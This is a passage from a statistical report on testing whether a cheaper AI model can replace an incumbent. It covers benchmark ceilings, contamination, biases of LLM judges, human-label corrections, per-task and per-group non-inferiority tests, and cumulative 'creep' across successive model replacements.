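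Even if a sound test showed that the eight models had equal deviation ratings, that would be weak evidence that one can replace another. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can be far from the reference because it is wrong or because it is correct in a different way, so two models with 80% deviation could differ greatly in how often they are wrong. The study has two useful controls. The ratings separate Claude and Gemini from the rest by about 30 percentage points, and they are almost the same for ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which both ran GPT-5.2. But neither control shows that the ratings could detect a moderate difference in correctness among the eight.

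Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when models cluster below a benchmark's ceiling, and note that the cause may lie in the models or in the benchmark. Aledhari and colleagues also leave open whether the band of scores they found reflects similar training, diminishing returns or a limit of the method. Harder questions would not identify the cause for models that already score near the floor. Scoring against several valid references, which Aledhari and colleagues recommend for future work, could separate wrong answers from valid but unusual ones.

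### Faulty and leaked items

Faulty items can create a ceiling well below 100%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. If a benchmark's tests reject every correct solution on 30% of its tasks, the highest honest score is 70%. An incumbent that scores 68% and a candidate that scores 66% are then both near the ceiling, even though their scores are far from 100%. On the sound tasks they score 97.1% and 94.3%, so the candidate fails twice as often.

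Tests can also accept wrong solutions, which hides failures by both models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. For a substitution claim, the subset needs its own margin, since in the example a loss of 2 percentage points on all tasks is a loss of 2.9 points on the sound ones.

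Contamination, meaning that a model saw the test items during training, can hide a real difference between two models. If both have memorised the answers, both score near the ceiling and the benchmark becomes less sensitive. If only the candidate has, the comparison is biased in its favour. Suppose the candidate's true success rate is 78%, against 84% for the incumbent, but a fifth of the items leaked into its training data and it solves all of those. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.78 = 82.4%, so the measured loss is 1.6 pp instead of 6 pp. A superiority test does not guard against this bias, because if two fifths of the items had leaked, the candidate would score 86.8% and appear to beat the incumbent. The third arm does not reveal the bias either, because the incumbent still beats the weak baseline by the usual amount. Fresh tasks, written after both models finished training, are a better safeguard.

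### When the evidence of sensitivity comes from older models

Few evaluations include a third arm, so evidence that a benchmark can tell models apart usually comes from earlier results. Drug trials without a placebo also depend on earlier results, and they assume that the old drug still works as well as it did then (the constancy assumption). The EMA considers this assumption risky when the earlier trials are old, because the standard of care may have changed since.

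Comparing two models on a benchmark assumes that a test which separated earlier models also separates these two. This can stop being true quickly. OpenAI writes in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release in August 2024. By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped using it because of flawed tests and contamination, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, OpenAI's audit found faults in SWE-Bench Pro.

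A benchmark's sensitivity therefore depends on which models are being compared and the range in which they score. Having once separated a model scoring 60% from one scoring 84% does not show that a benchmark can separate models scoring 96% and 97%. Changes to the prompt or the scoring script can also alter its sensitivity, even if the items stay the same.

EMA asks sponsors of trials without a placebo to compare the old drug's results, and their variability, with those of earlier trials. A team can do the same by checking whether the incumbent model still gets its earlier score and fails on similar tasks. It can also rerun two older models whose difference it already knows. If a trial's sensitivity is in doubt from the start, EMA advises against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo arm and says that a superiority trial may be the only feasible option. The same reasoning applies to a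 team with a saturated benchmark and no negative control.

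## Pairwise judges and the bias they bring

For open-ended work that a script can't score, such as drafting emails, evaluators often use a pairwise judge, a person or model that sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Model judges are much cheaper than people and can compare thousands of answers. But like a faulty scoring script, they can make a worse candidate look equal to the incumbent.

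### What a margin means on the win-rate scale

Both models answer each prompt, and the candidate scores 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually ½ for a tie. Its win rate is its average score. If W, T and L are the shares of wins, ties and losses, then

win rate = W + T/2 = ½ + (W − L)/2.

Two equally good models each have a win rate of 50%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the candidate is non-inferior if the data rule out a true win rate of 45% or less. Without ties, this means the candidate's answer is better in more than 45% of comparisons.

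A margin on the win-rate scale is looser than it looks because the formula halves the gap between wins and losses. At a win rate of 45%, losses exceed wins by 10 percentage points. The team can put its right-or-wrong results on the same scale by counting tasks that both models solve or both fail as ties. The candidate then has 60 wins, 70 losses and 870 ties, for a win rate of 49.5%. A limit of 45% would allow accuracy to fall from 84% to 74%, while a margin of 2 percentage points on accuracy corresponds to a limit of 49%. Writing the weaker of two emails is often less serious than failing a task, which may justify a wider margin, but the team still has to explain how much a lost comparison matters to its users.

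The score for one comparison has a variance of about 0.25 if there are no ties. The sample-size formula for the paired test then shows that the team needs about 620 comparisons to have an 80% chance of accepting an equally good candidate at the 45% limit, with a 5% error rate.

### Random errors pull the win rate towards 50%

That calculation assumes a judge that is always right. Suppose instead that the judge picks the better answer with probability a, whichever model wrote it. The candidate then gets a win when its answer is better and the judge is right, or when its answer is worse and the judge is wrong. If w is the true win rate,

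observed = a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w) = ½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½).

With a = 0.8, the observed win rate is 60% as far from ½ as the true one. A true win rate of 42% appears as 45.2%, which is above the 45% limit, so with enough comparisons the test accepts a candidate it should reject. The limit for the observed win rate should have been ½ − 0.6 × 0.05 = 47%. The last column below shows how many comparisons an equally good candidate needs for 80% power with the corrected limit.

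| Judge accuracy | A true 42% appears as | Correct limit on the observed scale | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42.0% | 45% | 620 |
| 90% | 43.6% | 46% | 970 |
| 80% | 45.2% | 47% | 1,720 |
| 70% | 46.8% | 48% | 3,860 |
| 60% | 48.4% | 49% | 15,460 |

A judge that picks winners at random gives every candidate a win rate of about 50%. With enough comparisons, even a terrible model will therefore pass a limit of 45% if the win rate isn't corrected for the judge's errors. Some real judges are nearly this inaccurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a benchmark on which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%.

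### Directional errors can hide the loss completely

A judge may also favour one model. Suppose it picks the candidate in 85% of the comparisons where the candidate's answer is better and in 25% of those where it is worse. The same true win rate of 42% now appears as

0.42 × 0.85 + 0.58 × 0.25 = 50.2%.

This judge is right in about 79% of these comparisons, almost as often as the judge with random errors and 80% accuracy. We therefore cannot tell from overall accuracy whether a judge's errors favour the candidate. With this judge, a true win rate of 45% appears as 52%, so a candidate would need an observed win rate clearly above 52% to pass.

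When the candidate's answer is better, the judge recognises this 85% of the time, which is its sensitivity q₁. When the incumbent's answer is better, the judge recognises this 75% of the time, which is its specificity q₀. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that such errors pull the observed win rate towards (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 50% only when q₀ and q₁ are equal. For this judge it is 62.5%, so every candidate with a lower true win rate looks better than it is.

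### The order of the answers

The order of the answers often affects a model judge's choice. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight model families made 9,312 judgments, comparing answers in both orders. They chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. With such judges, a candidate whose answer always came first could win more than three quarters of its comparisons against an equally good incumbent.

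When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. Random error alone cannot explain a rate above 50%. If a judge independently picks a given answer with probability p in each order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

The size and direction of position bias depend on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts 908 pairs of summaries as showing position bias when Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the bias in 142 pairs, favouring the second position in 68 and the first in 38.

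The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, records a win only when both verdicts agree and otherwise a tie. This removes position bias, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference on pairs where the verdict reverses. If the verdict reverses on 55.4% of pairs, regardless of which answer is better, and the judge gets all the others right, a true win rate of 42% appears as 0.554 × 0.5 + 0.446 × 0.42 = 46.4%, with each tie counting as half a win. A candidate that should fail a 45% threshold would therefore pass.

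A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open-weight judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with reference verdicts. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% to 50% of verdicts, depending on the judge. On MT-Bench, another set of comparisons, the share was lower, at 17% to 38%. On the JudgeBench pairs where the verdict did not change, the judges agreed with the reference only 60% to 69% of the time.

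Order effects may also be easy to miss when one answer is clearly better. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a "Flash" model with a weaker "Flash-Lite" version and found the same overall winner in all ten reruns, whichever model's answer came first, but it cautions that an order effect could still appear in closer pairs. A substitution claim usually involves close pairs, so the team should check the judge on answers of similar quality. One judge in that study also changed about 2.9% of its verdicts between runs, even with a fixed version and random sampling turned off.

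### Length and style

A judge may prefer a longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing. Suppose the candidate writes the longer answer for 700 of 1,000 prompts and wins 378 of those comparisons (54%), but wins only 102 of the other 300 (34%). Its raw win rate is 48%, but giving the two groups equal weight lowers it to 44%, below the 45% limit. An analyst can make a finer adjustment by fitting a regression that predicts the verdict from the difference in length, then calculating the win rate for answers of equal length. The AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard reports length-controlled win rates to reduce this bias.

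This adjustment can also remove a real advantage, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. Human verdicts help to distinguish such an advantage from bias in the judge. If people prefer the longer answers as strongly as the judge does, length is part of what users value and the team should not adjust for it. If they do not, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's results and then combining them.

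Style is harder to measure than length. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews studies of judges that favour their own answers and finds that style accounts for much of this bias. In one of these studies, judges favoured their own answers when the prompt concerned style, but not when they had to assess facts from retrieved documents. A team can therefore reduce the influence of style by asking the judge specific questions, such as whether a summary includes every decision a meeting reached. Such questions matter most for a distilled candidate, which may have learned the larger model's tone without its accuracy.

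### Preference for the judge's own family

Awuni and colleagues also measured whether judges favour answers from their own model family. No judge scored its own output. A Qwen judge gave Qwen answers much more support than other families' answers, but Qwen was also the strongest family, so the researchers compared how different judges treated the same answers. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points.

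| Family | Extra support from a judge of the same family | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 8.4 points | 5.6 to 11.1 |
| Yi 1.5 | 7.6 points | 5.0 to 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6 points | 5.0 to 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.4 points | 0.7 to 6.0 |

Candidates gained an average of 6.7 points when the judge came from their own model family, which is more than the 5-point margin. A candidate that wins 40% of comparisons with judges from other families might win nearly 47% with a judge from its own. Controlling for which answers people preferred left the effect almost unchanged.

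Some judges are biased against their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. This weakens an argument by Iyer and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge in their study of workflows. They argue that any self-preference would favour the Opus baseline and make their cheaper system look worse. If Opus 4.6 underrates its own answers, as Sonnet 4.5 does, the bias would help the cheaper system in that comparison. Their main comparison avoids this problem because OpenAI models produced both sets of answers.

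The simplest protection is a judge from a family unrelated to either model, or a panel of such judges. Evaluators should also hide the models' names. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reviews a study in which just labelling an answer as the judge's own changed its score. The judge still sees the writing itself, however, and Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, though they do not claim that predictability causes the effect.

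A judge may favour a distilled candidate that learned from outputs of the judge's model family, because the wording is familiar, even when another company sells the candidate. The team should ask which models supplied the training data, and choose the judges before seeing any verdicts. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, replacing a family-balanced panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, so a vendor that can try several panels has another way to get a favourable result.

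### How ties create apparent parity

Suppose the judge calls 80% of comparisons ties and the candidate wins 35% of the rest. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 47%. With 1,000 comparisons, the candidate has 70 wins and 130 losses. The 95% interval for the win rate runs from 45.6% to 48.4%, so the candidate passes a 45% threshold. Among the decided comparisons, the interval runs from about 28% to 42%.

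A third convention counts ties as successes. In the listening test in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, listeners preferred the small model's results to GPT-4o mini's, or rated them equally good, in 77.9% of 330 trials. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o mini was 72.1%. Both figures include the ties, so they add up to 150%, and the extra 50% is the share of ties. The small model therefore won about 28% of trials and lost about 22%. The table compares the three conventions.

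| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties as half | Ties excluded | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 7% | 80% | 13% | 47.0% | 35.0% | 87.0% |
| Small audio model | 27.9% | 50.0% | 22.1% | 52.9% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| No ties | 47% | 0% | 53% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

In the invented example, the candidate loses almost twice as often as it wins, yet "preferred or tied in 87% of comparisons" sounds like strong support for it. Readers can calculate all three figures from the separate shares of wins, ties and losses.

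Whether 47% is misleading depends on where the ties come from. If the two models write nearly identical answers to 80% of prompts, most users will notice no difference, and a result that includes those prompts fairly reflects their experience. If the ties come from a judge that reverses its verdict when the order changes, they provide little evidence about quality. Reports should count reversed pairs separately from pairs that the judge called equal in both orders. Human raters can then check a sample of each kind.

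### Correcting the win rate with human labels

If people judge a sample of the same pairs, the team can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and reverse their effect. Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

corrected win rate = (observed + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the judge that favoured the candidate, this gives (0.502 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.85 − 1) = 42%, the true value. It takes human verdicts as the truth, and it adds uncertainty because the team only has estimates of q₀ and q₁. Let p be the observed win rate over n comparisons and w the corrected one. In the human-labelled sample, let people prefer the candidate in m₁ pairs and the incumbent in m₀. The variance of the corrected win rate is then approximately

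[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + w²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

With 1,000 judged comparisons and 100 human labels of each kind, the standard error is 5.5 points and the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 53%. The candidate would have passed the 45% threshold on the uncorrected interval, which runs from 47% to 53%. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge would only reduce the standard error to 4.9 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

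Lee and colleagues tested the correction on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They used the human votes for a tenth of the pairs to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on the rest. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in at least 95% of random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to test a 5-point margin. When the more accurate GPT-4.1 was the judge, its raw verdicts ranked the six models correctly in 86% of splits, but the corrected figures did so in only 46%, because the correction added more noise than it removed bias.

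The team could instead estimate the win rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they assessed on the Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval data.

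Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two sources differently. It starts from the judge's win rate on all comparisons and adds the average difference between human and judge scores in the labelled sample. A refined version, PPI++, chooses how much weight λ to give the judge:

estimate = human win rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate on labelled pairs).

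If the judge is useless, the best λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. For the judge with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity, the best λ is about 0.6 when the models are equally good. The table gives the number of human labels needed for an 80% chance of accepting an equally good candidate at the 45% limit. It assumes a 5% error rate and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

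| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 620 |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | 1,080 |
| PPI++ | 390 |

PPI++ is a better choice than the method of Lee and colleagues for a team testing one substitution, because it needs far fewer labels. It requires labelled pairs that are representative of the rest, and the team can meet this requirement by drawing them at random from the comparisons it is already running. Lee and colleagues prefer their own method partly because it stays unbiased when the candidate wins more often in the labelled sample than elsewhere, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

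### When the judge's errors differ between models

Human labels are expensive, so a team may want to reuse judge error rates that it measured on other models, but this can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose the judge had 80% sensitivity and specificity in an earlier comparison, but has 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity for the new candidate. If the candidate's true win rate is 42%, the observed rate will be about 50.2%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives (0.502 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 50.3%.

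Fiedler shows how badly such reuse can fail, in a study where judges marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing pairs. The study tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the mathematics and biology parts of MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | True difference | Raw judge | Corrected with shared error rates | PPI++ with separate labels for each model |
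|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was truly better, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. This happened because the correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, and a small divisor magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and true error rates. The divisor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and the interval of +5.9 to +23.7 narrowly excluded the true value.

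Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor or treats the models differently. A small human check cannot show that the judge's error rates are equal across models. Iyer and colleagues compared their judge with two of the paper's authors on 100 workflows and found 91% agreement, but only 20 workflows came from each of the two models in their main comparison. At 91% agreement, the difference in agreement rates between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 9 points, which is larger than their 5-point margin.

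### Whether a judge can stand in for people

Anyone who uses a model in place of human raters is also claiming that it is an acceptable substitute for them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test this claim by leaving out one human annotator at a time. They measure how often the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the excluded person does, and how often the reverse is true. For each person, the null hypothesis is that the model's rate is lower than the person's by at least a margin ε. The model can replace the annotators if this hypothesis is rejected for at least half of them, after correcting for multiple tests. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 examples. Calderon and colleagues set ε to reflect the model's lower cost, an allowance that EMA rejects when sponsors plan a drug trial.

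That test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much agreement among the labels changes. The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model passes if the data rule out a loss of agreement as large as a tenth of the disagreement among people. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one default prompting method, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method.

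On a set of images with known labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. The test is less informative when people disagree, because its margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, but agreement was lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. If people hardly agree on which of two answers is better, a judge that chooses at random could pass, and it would then report every candidate as equal to its incumbent.

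A judge can also pass such a test and still have a directional bias. The two judges described earlier both agree with the truth in about 80% of comparisons, so they would look similar in a test of agreement. But the weak candidate gets 45.2% from one judge and 50.2% from the other.

### What a win rate hides

Even an accurate win rate does not measure how much worse a candidate's answers are when it loses. Suppose people rate all answers on a ten-point scale. One candidate wins 45 of 100 comparisons by one point and loses 55 by one point, so its average rating is 0.1 points below the incumbent's. Another also wins 45 by one point, but loses 50 by one point and five by eight, perhaps because its summaries reverse what a meeting decided. Its average is 0.45 points below the incumbent's. A candidate could even win 60 comparisons by one point, lose 35 by one point and five by eight, and still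 have a lower average than the incumbent.

One advantage of the listening test's five-point scale is that it records the size of a difference. But in an average rating, many small improvements can offset a few severe failures. The team should therefore have people read the answers that lost, count the serious errors and compare that count with a separate limit set in advance. It should read a sample of the winning answers too, since a biased judge may have preferred an answer with a serious error. If people read 300 randomly chosen answers from the candidate and find no serious error, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of such errors is still about 1%.

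## Several tasks, groups of users and repeated replacements

An average can also hide a large loss for one group of users. Suppose a tenth of the team's users write in Portuguese. The incumbent fails 16% of their tasks and the candidate fails 26%, a difference of 10 pp. The two models do equally well for everyone else. The overall loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 pp, so with enough tasks the candidate passes a 2 pp margin.

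In a milder case, from the benchmark results of Kübler and colleagues, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B satisfies a 3 pp margin over all six benchmarks combined. On MATH alone, it lost 4.0 pp (95% interval −5.2 to −2.8). A buyer might accept this copy as a general assistant but should not accept it as a mathematics tutor.

### Pooled averages, weighted averages and a pass on every task

A pooled average counts every item equally, so the largest benchmark has the most influence. In that set of six, MMLU-Pro supplies 48% of the items and MuSR only 3%. Averaging the six benchmark scores instead gives each benchmark the same influence. For the pruned and distilled copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods give results with opposite signs.

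| Benchmark | Items | Net difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | +0.1 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | −1.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | +5.4 |
| MATH | 5,000 | −6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | −3.5 |
| MuSR | 756 | +8.1 |
| All items pooled | 25,282 | −2.6 |
| Six benchmarks weighted equally | | +0.4 |

Neither set of weights reflects what a particular buyer needs. The team can instead weight each task by its share of real requests, or by that share multiplied by the cost of a failure, provided it fixes the weights before it sees the results. If task k has weight w_k, net difference d_k, discordance rate p_k and n_k items, the weighted difference is Σ w_k d_k and its standard error is approximately

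√(Σ w_k² p_k / n_k).

A task that makes up 60% of requests but has only 200 test items, with 13% discordance, contributes 1.5 percentage points to the standard error by itself. The team should therefore collect more items for the tasks with the largest weights.

In any average, a gain on one task can offset a loss on another. If that is unacceptable, the team can require the candidate to pass a separate non-inferiority test on every task. This rule, called an intersection–union test, needs no correction for multiple tests. If the candidate is unacceptably worse on at least one task, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that task, and having to pass the other tests as well cannot raise its chance of being accepted.

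The rule would be different if one pass out of ten were enough. A candidate whose true loss equalled the margin on all ten tasks would then pass at least one test 40% of the time, so each test would need a stricter error rate, such as 0.5%. Emmerson, Todd and Brown (2021), in *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials*, draw the same distinction for trials that compare several treatments. They judged that 39 of 65 such trials needed a correction, and 31 of those made one. Some statisticians see no need for a correction when each comparison supports a separate claim, though others disagree. Their argument could also apply to a team that decides separately about each task, but not to a vendor that advertises only the tasks its model passed.

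Requiring a candidate to pass every test makes it harder for a good one to succeed. If ten independent tests each have 90% power, a candidate as good as the original model passes all ten only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. Raising this to 80% requires about 97.8% power per test. At 13% discordance and a 2-percentage-point margin, that takes about 4,340 items per task, compared with 2,010 for 80% power on a single test.

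Small benchmarks are the main obstacle to passing on every task. Kübler and colleagues moved the Llama model from eight graphics processors to one, which in theory should not affect its answers. On IFEval's 541 prompts, the model failed 19 that it had passed before and passed 17 that it had failed. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −2.5 to +1.8 pp. Because the lower end is below −2 pp, the model fails a test with a 2 pp margin even when compared with itself. A team that wants a pass on every task has to enlarge its small test sets first.

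### Three tests for a loss somewhere among many tasks

Kübler and colleagues wanted to detect a degradation on any benchmark, so their null hypothesis is that accuracy is unchanged on all of them. They combined the benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up all the losses and gains and applies one McNemar test.
- The max-drop test standardises the drop on each benchmark and takes the largest. To find out how large that would be by chance, it simulates fair coin tosses for the disagreements on every benchmark many times.
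- Fisher's method computes a p-value for each of the T benchmarks and adds them up as −2 Σ ln p. With no degradation, this sum follows a known distribution (chi-squared with 2T degrees of freedom).

They compared the tests in simulations with 1 to 20 tasks, 500 to 10,000 items per task and 10% discordance. With no degradation, each test raised a false alarm at most about 5% of the time. The pooled test was the most powerful when every task lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and the max-drop test was the most powerful when only one task lost accuracy, by 1.6 points. Fisher's method ranked between them in power in both cases. Their rule of flagging a model if any one of the tests flags it could in principle raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the simulated rate was lower.

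The choice of test affected the result for a copy of the Llama model with 8-bit weights. Over all six benchmarks it had 577 losses and 549 gains, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. On GPQA it had 17 losses and 4 gains. The max-drop test and Fisher's method gave p-values of 0.014 and 0.013. The pooled test did not detect the drop on GPQA because GPQA supplies less than 5% of the items. Even so, the 95% interval on GPQA runs from −1.8 to −0.3 pp, so a buyer with a 2 pp margin could accept the loss. A practical advantage of the pooled test is that splitting a benchmark into subtasks doesn't change its result, whereas it does change the other two p-values.

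### Choosing groups of users in advance

The same rules apply to groups of users, except that the team has to define the groups itself, while benchmarks come already defined. It should use features it knows before either model answers, such as language, customer or type of document, and give priority to the groups that a failure would harm most. If it searches the results for groups in which the candidate did badly, it will usually find some. With 20 separate groups and no true difference in any of them, at least one shows a significant loss at the 5% level 64% of the time. A team that wants to search can look for weak groups in one half of the data and test them on the other half.

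In small groups, a non-significant result is especially weak evidence that the candidate is no worse. Suppose 100 of the team's tasks come from Portuguese speakers, with 9 losses and 4 gains. The one-sided p-value is 0.13, but the 95% interval runs from −12 to +2 pp, so the candidate could still be much worse for these users.

A team could workably set a 2 pp margin for all users together and a 5 pp margin for each of five named groups, if a 5 pp loss would be tolerable for the people in those groups. If the two models are discordant on 13% of tasks, the team needs about 590 tasks per group for an 80% chance that an equally good candidate passes all five group tests. It can collect extra tasks from a small group, then weight that group by its true share when calculating the overall average. If it can't collect enough tasks, it can keep the incumbent model for that group.

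### Creep

Small losses can also add up over repeated replacements. Suppose a team replaces its model five times, and each new model is 1.5 pp less accurate than the last and passes a test with a 2 pp margin. Each claim that the new model is within the margin of the previous one is true, but accuracy has fallen by 7.5 pp in total, from 84% to 76.5%.

In medicine, "biocreep" is the loss of effectiveness that can build up when each new treatment is tested only against the previous one. Schumi and Wittes describe a drug A that beats placebo, a drug B that is non-inferior to A, and a drug C that is non-inferior to B. If the margins are too wide, C may be less effective than placebo. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about coronary stents when each generation is compared only with the one before it. Some of the trials it covers allowed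 the rate of bad outcomes to rise by more than half. Three successive increases of 50% would multiply the rate by about 3.4.

It is less clear how often creep happens. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of trials and varied how good the new drugs were, which drug served as the comparator and whether its effect changed between trials. Creep was rare unless the constancy assumption failed. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, reaches the less reassuring conclusion stated in its title.

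Creep could be rare partly because a model that is slightly worse, but within the margin, often fails the test. With 2,010 tasks, a 2 pp margin and 13% discordance, a model that is 1.5 pp worse passes only 15% of the time, and five such models in a row would all pass about once in 12,000 attempts. But model evaluations can be much larger than drug trials. With 32,150 tasks, each of these models passes 80% of the time and all five pass 33% of the time. Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that a worse model passes. If a team tests ten models that are each 1.5 pp worse, on separate samples of 2,010 tasks, the chance that at least one passes is about 81%.

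Flaws in the trials can make creep faster. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The wrongly accepted drug then becomes the comparator in the next trial, which lowers the standard for the next drug. An AI evaluation would have the same flaw if the serving software silently sent some of the candidate's requests to the incumbent whenever the candidate was overloaded.

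### Comparing with a fixed original

The remedy is to compare every candidate with the same original. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the reference drug's placebo-controlled trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids creep across successively shorter courses of treatment by testing all durations in one trial. In the example above, the second replacement would be 3 pp worse than the original, so a test against the original with a 2 pp margin would reject it at least 95% of the time.

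A candidate should be compared with the current model as well as the original. If the team now uses a model that solves 90% of tasks, switching to a candidate that solves 83% would lower the success rate by 7 pp, even though the candidate is within 2 pp of the original's 84%. By the intersection–union argument, the team can require the candidate to pass against both models without correcting for the second test.

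However, suppliers often withdraw the original model, as Verint's regular migrations show. Before that happens, the team can save the model's answers to a large set of tasks and keep the scoring script. It can then run any later candidate on the same tasks and make a paired comparison. If the team improves the script, it can rescore the old answers. But the saved tasks gradually become less like current requests and may leak into the training data of later models, and the team can't replace them with new tasks because the retired model is no longer available to answer them.

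Without saved answers, the team can add up the differences from the successive comparisons. If each of the five used a fresh sample of 2,010 tasks, each difference has a standard error of 0.8 pp and their sum has one of 1.8 pp. An estimated total loss of 7.5 pp then has a 95% interval of about 4 to 11 pp. This sum also assumes that each difference would be the same on today's requests. (Safety comparisons can form chains of the same kind, which a later section covers.)

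### Sending only some requests to the cheap model

A team can also keep the expensive model for the requests that need it. A cascade sends each request to the cheap model first and passes it on to the expensive one if the answer looks doubtful, whereas a router picks a model before either has answered. If the cheap model costs 1 cent per request, the expensive one costs 5 cents and the cascade passes on 25% of requests, the average cost is 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.25 cents. At these prices, a cascade that passes on more than 80% of requests costs more than using the expensive model for everything.

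The difficult part of a cascade is deciding which of the cheaper model's answers look doubtful enough to pass to the expensive model. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) studies cascades that sort and filter large document collections. The user sets a target, such as agreeing with the expensive model on 90% of records, and an acceptable probability of missing it. In some of the paper's tests, an earlier method called SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time when the user had allowed 10%. SUPG relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows, but people usually set the threshold for passing answers on from small samples. The paper's method, BARGAIN, has a guarantee that holds for small samples, and it reduced calls to the expensive model by up to 86% more than SUPG did.

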